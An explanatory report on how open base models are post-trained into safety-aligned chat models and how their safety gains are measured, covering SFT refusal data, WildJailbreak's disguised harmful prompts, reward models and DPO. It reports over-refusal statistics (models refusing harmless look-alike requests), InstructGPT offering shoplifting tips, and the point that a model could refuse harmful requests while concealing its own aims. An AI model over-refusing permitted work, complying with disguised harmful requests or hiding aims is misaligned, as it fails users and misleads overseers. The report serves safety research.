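# Turning open base language models into safety-aligned chat models, and measuring how much safer they become

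## What are base models, chat variants and safety gains?

A base model is a language model trained to predict text, using a very large collection of web pages, papers, code and other writing. A chat variant is a base model that developers have trained further to answer users in dialogue. All of this further training is called post-training, and one of its aims is safety, meaning that the chat variant should help with ordinary requests and decline those that would help someone do harm. A safety gain is the change in a stated safety measure between a chat variant and a stated comparison model, often the base model. Several organisations now release base models, chat variants and the data behind them, so outsiders can measure safety gains and sometimes find out what caused them.

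### Why a base model makes a poor assistant

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that real documents become more probable under this formula. The formula treats questions like any other text. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard example: after "What is the capital of France?", a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, which would be a good prediction if the text were a quiz sheet.

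When a base model fails to answer a question well, it seldom lacks the knowledge. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling statute and a calendar note about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat variant from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) report in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models tend to respond to a question by repeating it, inventing more questions, adding background or answering it badly.

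### Two requests, three models

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows outputs from OpenAI's base model GPT-3 next to outputs from InstructGPT, a version the team had trained to follow instructions. A harmless prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote further definitions, each followed by the same instruction to use the word in a sentence. InstructGPT wrote about a woman named Lori who stumbled on the right job.

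Ouyang and colleagues also gave both models a harmful prompt, which asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 again produced more questions, including one about getting away with murder. InstructGPT warned that no method was certain, then offered a paragraph of tips. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to their training data, which prioritized helpfulness. They picked the prompt by hand and show one output per model, so the outputs illustrate a mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

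GPT-3 looks safer here only because it failed to help the thief, for the same reason it failed to use "serendipity" in a sentence. It did not refuse either request. This failure offers little protection, because Lin and colleagues got assistant-style answers from base models using only a system prompt and three worked examples.

The evidence for the third model comes from a different model family. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA 7B for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* on 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals of harmful requests. Models trained on general instructions alone sometimes complied with malicious requests. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the mix, made the model substantially safer without much loss on standard benchmarks. A model trained this way should decline the shoplifting question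 and still write the sentence about serendipity. Models trained with too many safety examples refused harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about killing weeds, a fault known as over-refusal.

These cases show why the choice of comparison model matters so much. A general-only control is the same base model given the same chat training without the safety data. If S is a safety score on which higher means safer, the gain over the base model splits in two:

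S(safety-trained) − S(base) = [S(general-only) − S(base)] + [S(safety-trained) − S(general-only)]

The first bracket is the effect of learning to follow instructions, which the shoplifting example suggests can be negative. The second is the effect of the safety data. The total can therefore be small even when safety training had a large effect, if that effect mostly made up for safety lost in learning to follow instructions.

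### How much of the model changes

Lin and colleagues compared base and chat models token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 queries, then checked how the base model ranked each token in those answers, given the query and the answer so far. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and within its top three 92.2% of the time. Disagreements were larger near the start of an answer and mostly involved stylistic words and words that introduce caution or refusal, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry".

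Lin and colleagues read this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that chat training mainly selects a manner of speaking, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. But the base model always continued from words the chat model had already written, and once an answer opens with an apology and "I cannot", either model is likely to continue with a refusal. The two models could therefore agree on most tokens in this test and still give opposite answers to the same harmful request.

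Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong as a general account. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is much more than a change in style. But his objection is about capabilities and does not overturn the finding about where refusals begin.

### The usual order of training stages

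InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022 by training a model on example answers, collecting human rankings of model outputs, and then using those rankings for reinforcement learning. In 2023, open projects such as Alpaca and Vicuna tuned Meta's LLaMA on example conversations, and Meta released Llama 2-Chat. Later that year, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 brought a simpler form of preference training to open models.

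*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a full modern training sequence, with three stages that build the base model and three that turn it into a chat variant. The last three, called post-training, are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer of a pair more likely; and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training adjusts it according to their scores. The amounts below are for the 32-billion-parameter "Think" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

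| Stage | Consumes | Produces | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic PDFs, code | A model that continues text | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Selected text, rich in maths, code and question answering | A stronger text model | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs, then merged |
| Long-context extension | Long documents mixed with mid-training data | The finished base model, with a window of about 65,000 tokens | 100 billion tokens |
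| SFT | Prompts with example answers | The first checkpoint that converses | 2.25 million examples |
| DPO | Prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer | A checkpoint that favours the preferred kind | 200,000 pairs |
| RL | Prompts and a way to score answers | The final chat variant | About 105,000 prompts |

The base stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs.

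SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on different data. Developers also usually mask the prompt, so that the model learns to predict answers and not users' questions. Lambert's companion code lets readers watch SFT change a one-billion-parameter model. The model rambles and repeats the prompt at first, but after a few hundred training steps it answers briefly and stops.

In Olmo 3, safety data makes up about 86,000 of the 2.25 million SFT examples and about 12,000 of the 200,000 preference pairs. The RL prompts cover instruction-following, mathematics, coding and general chat, with no separate safety category.

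The distinction between base and chat models is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in mid-training. A comparison against their base model therefore starts from a model that has already seen material resembling chat training, not just raw web text.

Not every developer follows this order. DeepSeek R1 went through SFT and RL twice. For several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, developers train separate specialists after a shared initial stage, then distil them into one final model.

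### The chat template

Post-training does not give a model a new way of reading. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, explains, chat models still continue a sequence of tokens. Software must therefore flatten a conversation into one stretch of text. A chat template is the set of fixed markers, and the rule for placing them, that separates user turns from model turns in that text. Lambert prints a widely used template. For a single question it produces the following pieces, in this order:

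| Piece of text | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A marker for the beginning of the sequence | Tells the model that a new text starts |
| A turn-opening marker, the word "system", the developer's instructions, a turn-closing marker | Sets standing instructions that the user normally does not see |
| A turn-opening marker, the word "user", the question, a turn-closing marker | Carries the request |
| A turn-opening marker and the word "assistant", with nothing after them | Leaves the text at the point where an answer belongs |

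Hugging Face warns that without a marker at the end of the prompt to start the assistant's reply, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Templates also vary between models built on the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which both come from Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct's template marks where user messages begin and end, while Zephyr-7B's labels each speaker. Using the wrong markers can make either model perform far worse.

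Safety scores also change with the template. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested models that had been trained in chat format to imitate a teacher model. It measured their safety on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, while removing parts of the template step by step. In several of the reduced formats, the models were less safe than the ones they were trained from, especially when the markers for beginnings and endings were missing. No single component explained the whole loss. A published safety score therefore applies to a model used with a particular prompt format.

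### Three senses of "safe"

In model releases, "safety" refers to at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others. Bianchi and colleagues define safety as "stopping models from following malicious instructions and generating toxic content", which combines two of these properties.

In the shoplifting example, safety means declining harmful requests. Developers often measure this by attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers unsafely.

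Avoiding toxic or biased text is different from refusing harmful requests, because a model can write an insult or a stereotype in reply to an innocent prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, and it reliably wrote very toxic text when told to be biased. InstructGPT also gave advice on shoplifting, so a drop in toxicity doesn't show that a model will refuse harmful requests.

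A model resists adversarial prompts if it still refuses requests that are worded to get around its refusals. In *LLM360 K2*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) included a small set of refusal examples in the first version of their 65-billion-parameter chat model, but found that adversarial attacks still often led to unsafe or inconsistent answers. A low attack success rate on plainly worded requests would not have revealed this weakness.

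Tests made of prompts and answers mostly don't measure how a model behaves as an agent or whether it has hidden aims. A model that runs commands or sends messages for a user can do damage without writing anything objectionable. A model could also refuse every harmful request while pursuing an aim it conceals.

### Open-weight and fully open releases

Many models that people call "open source" are open-weight. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete parameters and tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to obtain the model's probabilities for any input. That is enough for a study like Lin and colleagues' token comparison. The developer does not have to release the training data or training code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies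 Meta's Llama models as open-weight.

A fully open release adds the training data and code, and usually intermediate checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a release as fully open only if its licence also places no restrictions on use. The data, code and checkpoints matter more than the licence for tracing a safety gain. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes checkpoints from every major stage, from pretraining through SFT, DPO and RL. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) comes with a separate repository for each post-training stage, the SFT mixture and the preference pairs. Liu and colleagues published the data they used for safety tuning.

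*What Carries Forward?* (2026) audited 41 selected model entries and classed 27 as open-weight and 14 as open source or reproducible. The audit covered only pretraining, so even those 14 may not disclose their safety data.

Anyone can measure how far the chat variant in an open-weight pair differs from its base, but finding the cause is much harder. A general-only control requires removing the safety examples and repeating the training, which only the developer can do. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether test prompts leaked into the training set, a problem that *Instella* (2025) raises about undisclosed data in general.

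In the *Olmo 3* results, Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 68.8 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B scored 69.0 on the same safety evaluation. Ettinger and colleagues also report that the Olmo model scored 64.8 after SFT and 65.3 after DPO, so most of the rise after SFT came during RL, and readers can look up which prompts that stage used. Alibaba, however, has not released the base model of Qwen 3 32B, so outsiders cannot calculate its gain over that base.

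## What examples teach a base model to answer and to refuse?

Olmo 3 Think 32B had reached most of its final safety score by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), when models usually first learn to refuse. Developers teach them both to answer and to refuse using prompts paired with example responses.

### How SFT works

For each example, software writes the prompt and the answer into the chat template, and the model predicts each token as in pretraining. Only the tokens in the answer count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, write it as:

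L = −Σᵢ δᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here tᵢ is the token at position i, and δᵢ is 1 if that token belongs to the answer and 0 if it belongs to the prompt. The probabilities of the answer tokens still depend on the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is a harmful request and the example answer begins "I cannot help". With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Correct token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
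|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| cannot | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| help | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 5.12 | | 0.43 |

Before training, the model would write this phrase with a probability of 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.6, or 0.6%. After training, the probability is about 65%. The word "cannot" accounts for three quarters of the initial loss because the base model gives more probability to words such as "can". It also gets the largest correction, because training raises a correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This value is 0.98 for "cannot" and only 0.40 for "help". SFT can therefore turn compliance into refusal by changing a few words near the start of an answer, where Lin and colleagues found that base and chat models differ most.

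In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) turned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into a chat model by training it for two passes over a mix of 939,344 prompts, which took six hours on 32 GPUs. They also found that the rule for averaging the loss affects the result. In a batch with a 20-token refusal and a 980-token essay, the refusal has half the weight if the software averages within each answer first, but only 2% if it treats all tokens equally. They chose equal weight per token because it generally gave better benchmark results. Refusals are often short, so a developer who copies a safety mix but not the averaging rule could end up with a model that refuses more or less often than the original.

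SFT also ties a model's answers to the template used in training. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model with one family of templates, then asked an intermediate checkpoint four questions in both familiar and unfamiliar formats. The average probability the model assigned to the tokens it generated fell from 0.66 in the familiar formats to 0.35 in the unfamiliar ones, where its answers also went completely off topic, such as describing a photo when asked about photosynthesis.

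### Three kinds of safety example

In a plain harmful request, the user openly asks for something dangerous or abusive. In an adversarial request, the user has the same aim but disguises it, for example with a fictional setting. The example answer to both is a refusal. A harmless look-alike, such as a question about where to shoot a photo, shares words or form with harmful requests, and its example answer provides the help requested.

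*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, an open collection of 262,000 prompts with answers that covers all three kinds and splits the look-alikes into plain and adversarial ones. It has about 50,000 harmful and 50,000 harmless plain prompts, and about 83,000 harmful and 79,000 harmless adversarial ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. Language models then reworded the plain prompts using disguises that the team found in logs of real conversations. Each adversarial harmful request is paired with the refusal written for its plain version.

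The team trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, and on different parts of WildJailbreak. The columns below show the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered and the percentage of harmless requests that it refused, so lower is better.

| Safety examples added | Plain harmful, answered | Plain harmless, refused | Adversarial harmful, answered | Adversarial harmless, refused |
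|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 8.4 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| All kinds | 3.1 | 8.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 6.4 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial only, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Harmful only, plain and adversarial | 5.7 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 54.4 |

When trained without adversarial examples, the model declined almost every plain harmful request but answered more than half of the disguised ones. A model trained only on adversarial examples still answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests. When trained without harmless look-alikes, the model refused 54.4% of harmless requests written in an adversarial style, apparently because it had learned to refuse anything in that style.

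The adversarial test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so models trained on those prompts score better on this test than they would on unfamiliar attacks. On a separate set of adversarial prompts written by people, attack success fell from 66.0% with no safety data to 36.7% with harmful examples only and 14.0% with all kinds of safety data. The harmless look-alikes seem to have helped the model recognise unfamiliar attacks as well as avoid needless refusals.

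Plain look-alikes made much less difference in this experiment, where refusals of plain harmless requests stayed between 6% and 10%. But when Bianchi and colleagues used 2,000 safety examples, the most they tried, their model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless look-alikes. The two studies used different base models, general data and ways of judging answers, so the cause of the gap isn't clear. A large and varied set of general examples may reduce overcaution somewhat, as look-alikes do.

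A small experiment by Menezes and colleagues supports this. They held the safety data fixed at 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate requests, and changed only the share of general examples in the mix. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% when general data made up 10% of the mix to 5.9% at 50%. It rose to 11.8% at 60%, but with 34 test prompts that is a difference of two answers. The high over-refusal at low shares of general data is more convincing, because an earlier version of the model with about 11% general data had refused half of the harmless prompts.

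A model can also learn to respond to the form of a request instead of its content. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which builds multilingual safety data from templates, points out that safety data can pair short task requests almost only with refusals. A model could then learn to refuse any one-sentence request that begins with "Write" or "Explain". To prevent this, the paper's training mix includes short harmful prompts that a language model has rewritten as harmless requests with the same opening. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I…?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions.

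### Tülu 3 with and without its safety data

Lambert and colleagues included three safety datasets in the SFT mix for Tülu 3. CoCoNot supplied 10,983 prompts for teaching a model when not to comply. Some are unsafe, while others are incomplete, have no definite answer, or treat the model as if it were human. WildJailbreak and a similar dataset, WildGuardMix, each supplied 50,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Together the three datasets made up 11.8% of the mix.

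The team also removed training prompts that overlapped heavily with its test prompts, which cut about 1% of WildGuardMix and slightly less of WildJailbreak. WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations between users and chatbots, had the largest overlap with the safety tests and lost 5.4% of its examples. Checking only the safety training sets would have missed most of the leaked test prompts.

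Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without the three safety datasets to measure their effect. The safety score is an average over six tests, and higher is better in every row.

| Test | With safety data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 61.3 | 59.4 |
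| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 12.4 |

Lambert and colleagues conclude that safety data is "generally orthogonal" to the rest of the mix, meaning that it changes safety but has little effect on other skills. Across the eleven tests other than safety, the average was 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it. This gap is small, since the overall average moved by 0.3 points when the team repeated the full training with five random seeds. The safety data may have helped slightly, but the model trained without it also had 12% fewer examples, and the team found that scores generally rose with more data of any kind.

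The experiment removed all three safety sets at once, so it can't show what each one contributed, though Lambert and colleagues say that contrastive prompts, such as the harmless counterparts in CoCoNot, helped prevent over-refusal. The general-only control, trained without these sets, may still have learned to refuse. It scored 74.7, which is high for a model with no safety data, and general data often contains refusals because much of it consists of answers from chatbots that already refuse.

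The WildJailbreak team measured this effect using the older Tülu 2 mix, which had no large safety set. A model trained on the mix answered only 20.8% of plain harmful requests. The figure rose to 59.1% after the team filtered out every answer containing typical refusal phrases, including some confusing ones that opened with a refusal and then complied. An 18-point gain over a control that still contains refusals therefore probably understates what safety examples can do. Menezes and colleagues started from a model that almost never refused. It gave safe answers to about 1–3% of harmful test requests after SFT on 291,223 general examples, and to 97.2% after training on the safety examples.

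The SFT mix for Olmo 3 Instruct still includes the three Tülu 3 safety sets, at almost the same sizes as in 2024. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 post-training data, lists 10,957 examples from CoCoNot, 49,373 from WildGuardMix and 49,965 from WildJailbreak. The answers in the mix have changed more than the prompts. Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. They also started this SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so the Instruct model had already been through one round of chat training before it saw these examples.

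### How much safety data a model needs

The WildJailbreak team also varied the quantity of safety data, mixing increasing amounts into 150,000 general examples. It counted a response as satisfactory if the model declined a harmful request or answered a harmless one. Adding 2,000 safety examples improved results significantly. Getting above 95% satisfactory responses took up to 60,000 safety examples, including both plain and adversarial ones.

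With all 200,000 examples, the effect on general ability was small and mixed. The model's score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn test conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, rose from 5.84 to 6.29. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, another test of chat quality, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

Other studies needed far fewer examples. Bianchi and colleagues took questions from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, turned them into instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies. When they read answers from the model trained without safety data, 44 of the first 50 were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and was much lower with 500 to 1,000. The results were similar for LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B. Menezes and colleagues reached their 97.2% with 1,539 refusals, written for only 465 different harmful prompts.

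These numbers differ partly because the studies set different targets. Bianchi and colleagues tested direct requests and deliberately left out adversarial ones. The WildJailbreak target of 95% also covers disguised requests and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A few hundred examples can teach a model to decline obviously harmful requests, and most of the additional data covers disguised requests and borderline cases.

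Adding more poor data may not help at all. When the WildJailbreak team added older public safety sets to its general mix, the model answered 66.0% of plain harmful requests, compared with 59.1% without them. The team attributes this to the sets having been made for preference training. The "preferred" answer in these sets is only better than the one it is paired with, and may still be a bad example to copy.

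*DataRx* (2026) also finds that the quality of safety examples matters. It added them while training existing chat models on mathematics problems, so that the models would keep refusing harmful requests. A few examples from the Aegis safety set sharply reduced attack success, though adding more sometimes raised it again. With examples from another set, BeaverTails, safety got worse as their share grew. These models had already been through safety training, so the result may not carry over to base models.

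Even carefully assembled training mixes can contain examples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found several in Dolci, the open post-training data behind Olmo 3, by using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity.

### What the base model already knows

If a hundred examples can start to change how a model treats harmful requests, the base model probably doesn't learn what harm is from those examples. Several experiments have tried to find out how much it already knows about harm before this training.

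Lin and colleagues got assistant-style answers from base models with URIAL, a system prompt and three worked examples that total only about 1,000 tokens. In one example, the user asks about hurting a friend who stole money, and the answer offers sympathy and better ideas. ChatGPT rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, the safety of answers to 200 harmful requests. The base Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 with a bare template, 4.29 with URIAL and 4.97 with an eight-example version of URIAL. Meta's chat version of the model scored 5.00.

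Llama 2 70B scored 1.50 with a bare template and 4.88 with the system prompt and a single example, which was about renewable energy. Although the prompt contained no example of a refusal, it said that the assistant should be harmless and could decline some requests, and the model applied that description to requests it hadn't seen.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models and found that most base models with URIAL scored lower on MT-Bench than their official chat variants. The gap was widest in the second turn of a conversation, where Llama 3 8B scored 4.65 with URIAL and its chat variant scored 7.42. Part of URIAL's success came from its settings for choosing tokens. With those settings, the base model Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 in the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.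 MT-Bench measures helpfulness, so these results don't contradict the safety scores, but they show that prompting is a weaker substitute for SFT than the first study suggested, especially in longer conversations.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the questions from the worked examples and kept the answers. The first-turn score fell only slightly, from 6.99 to 6.94. When they paired the answers with the wrong questions, the score dropped to 5.04.

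An and colleagues applied the same idea to training. Their method, response tuning, deletes the prompt from every SFT example, so the model trains only on the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the answer after it. Human raters accepted 1–6% of the base models' outputs before tuning. After response tuning on 52,000 answers, they accepted 97% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 99% after ordinary SFT.

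For the safety test, An and colleagues added up to 500 refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' data to 1,000 general examples. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests refused across four test sets when the general examples came from a dataset called Alpaca.

| Base model | SFT, no refusals added | SFT, 100 refusals | SFT, 500 refusals | Answers only, 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
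| Gemma 2 9B | 32 | 86 | 92 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 82 | 91 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20 | 85 | 89 | 49 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 19 | 79 | 90 | 45 |

With ordinary SFT, the first 100 refusals produced most of the gain in refusing harmful requests in all four models. Training on responses alone, without the requests, worked almost as well for Gemma 2 9B but much less well for the other three. The results also depended on the general examples. With a different set, LIMA, the responses-only version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 85% of harmful requests, compared with 77% for the ordinary version. An and colleagues conclude that pretraining teaches models to understand instructions and recognize unsafe ones. This is plausible, because the responses-only models had to infer which requests the refusals belonged to. But the refusals made this easier by naming what the assistant wouldn't help with, typically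 something like breaking into a house, and the model could match that topic to a request.

Bianchi and colleagues' opinion questions give further evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge before it sees safety examples. Their model trained without safety data gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but often wrote an argument for the same claim when told to. It could already judge the claim correctly but lacked the habit of acting on that judgement. Safety examples seem to supply that habit for requests that resemble the ones in training, which would explain why a model trained only on plain requests still answers so many disguised ones.

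A possible flaw in all these experiments is that the base model may have picked up refusals from other chat models during pretraining, since web text now includes many chatbot conversations. An and colleagues checked their main result on OLMo 7B, whose developers report that its pretraining data contained no text in a chat format, and found that it held. The same check would be weaker evidence on a newer base model such as Olmo 3, whose mid-training included instruction data.

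## What do preference training and reinforcement learning add?

SFT doesn't directly show a model which answers are worse than the example, and the quality of the examples is limited by their writers' ability. Preference training and RL instead use judgements of answers, usually answers that a model wrote. These two stages added little to the safety score of Olmo 3 Think 32B, but in other experiments they more than doubled the share of safe answers. Much of the difference comes from the quality of the SFT data and from what the later stages reward.

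### Llama 2-Chat in 2023

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed public account of how a developer trained a large open-weight chat model for safety. The models are now outdated, but most later methods change only one part of this training procedure.

Meta's team stopped collecting example answers for safety after a few thousand, because the model's safe replies were often more detailed than the average annotator's. Annotators then wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and picked the safer of two model responses. Other annotators compared responses for helpfulness. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in all.

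These comparisons trained reward models, which are copies of the chat model that output a score instead of text. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r to prompt x, the loss is:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) − m)

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The margin m is larger when the annotator strongly preferred one answer, so the model learns to score such pairs further apart.

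Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two aims can conflict. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed 62.8% of the time and the safety model 64.5%. These rates are low because many pairs of answers were nearly equal in quality. When annotators had called one answer significantly better, the safety model agreed with them 94.3% of the time.

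RL needs a single score for each answer, so the team combined the safety and helpfulness scores with a rule. The rule used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. The tags therefore mattered a great deal, because an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt could easily be rewarded for being helpful.

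The team also used safety context distillation. They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a harmful prompt, collected the model's answer, and then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. The instruction sometimes made good answers vague, so they kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

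The table compares the base models with the finished chat models. ToxiGen measures the percentage of toxic outputs, and TruthfulQA measures the percentage of answers that are both true and informative.

| Model | ToxiGen, base | ToxiGen, chat | TruthfulQA, base | TruthfulQA, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.25 | 0.00 | 33.29 | 57.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24.60 | 0.01 | 50.18 | 64.14 |

These gains come from all of post-training, and Meta published no results on these tests for a control model post-trained only on general data. Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

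A separate experiment better isolates the effect of the safety data. Touvron and colleagues kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and raised the number of safety examples in steps from zero to about 100,000. The average safety score rose a lot, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. But Meta's own reward models produced both scores, and the models trained on more safety data refused harmless prompts containing words like "bomb" more often.

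### How DPO works

Llama 2-Chat's RL stage needed reward models and new answers sampled from the model as it trained. DPO needs neither, and its loss is derived from the same objective that RL uses.

A model that only maximised the reward could drift towards odd text that happens to score well. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint:

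maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the model in training, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from the model in training. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the fact that this objective has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as:

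π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model, π*, multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by the sum Z(x) so that the probabilities add to 1. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never above zero and equals zero only when π = π*, so the maximum is at π = π*.

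Nobody can calculate Z(x), because it runs over every possible answer. But rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The standard model of preferences, called Bradley–Terry, sets the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the two Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

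L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

Suppose y_w is a refusal, y_l is an unsafe answer and β is 0.1. Training starts with the model equal to the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. Later, the refusal's log-ratio is 2, so the refusal is about 7.4 times as probable as at the start. The unsafe answer's log-ratio is −3, so that answer is about a twentieth as probable as at the start. The margin is now 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474.

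The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.474, although the refusal would then be only 37% as probable as at the start. The lost probability must go to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not ensure that those answers are safe. *Direct Preference Optimization* also leaves open how well DPO works on unfamiliar prompts compared with an explicit reward model. This matters a lot for safety because attackers look for prompts unlike those in training.

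### Why one preference label is not enough

Suppose the two answers to the shoplifting question are a list of tips and a refusal. An annotator judging helpfulness picks the tips, and one judging safety picks the refusal. If the data records only which answer is "better", the model learns whatever mixture of the two standards the annotators applied.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the dataset of the same name, collected separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. It found that scores from a helpfulness reward model did not correlate significantly with whether an answer was safe.

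Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, trained models on either helpfulness or harmlessness labels and kept the rest of DPO the same. They used about 27,000 pairs of answers in which annotators had marked the more helpful answer, the safer answer, and whether each answer was safe. They tested the models on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble unsafe ones. The model trained on helpfulness labels responded safely to 14.5% of the unsafe prompts and refused none of the harmless ones. The model trained on harmlessness labels responded safely to 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and refused 4% of the harmless ones.

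The safer of two answers can still be unsafe. In Meta's safety comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, both answers were unsafe in 35% of cases, and the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe in only 18%. Ordinary DPO on the unsafe pairs would make one harmful answer more probable relative to the other.

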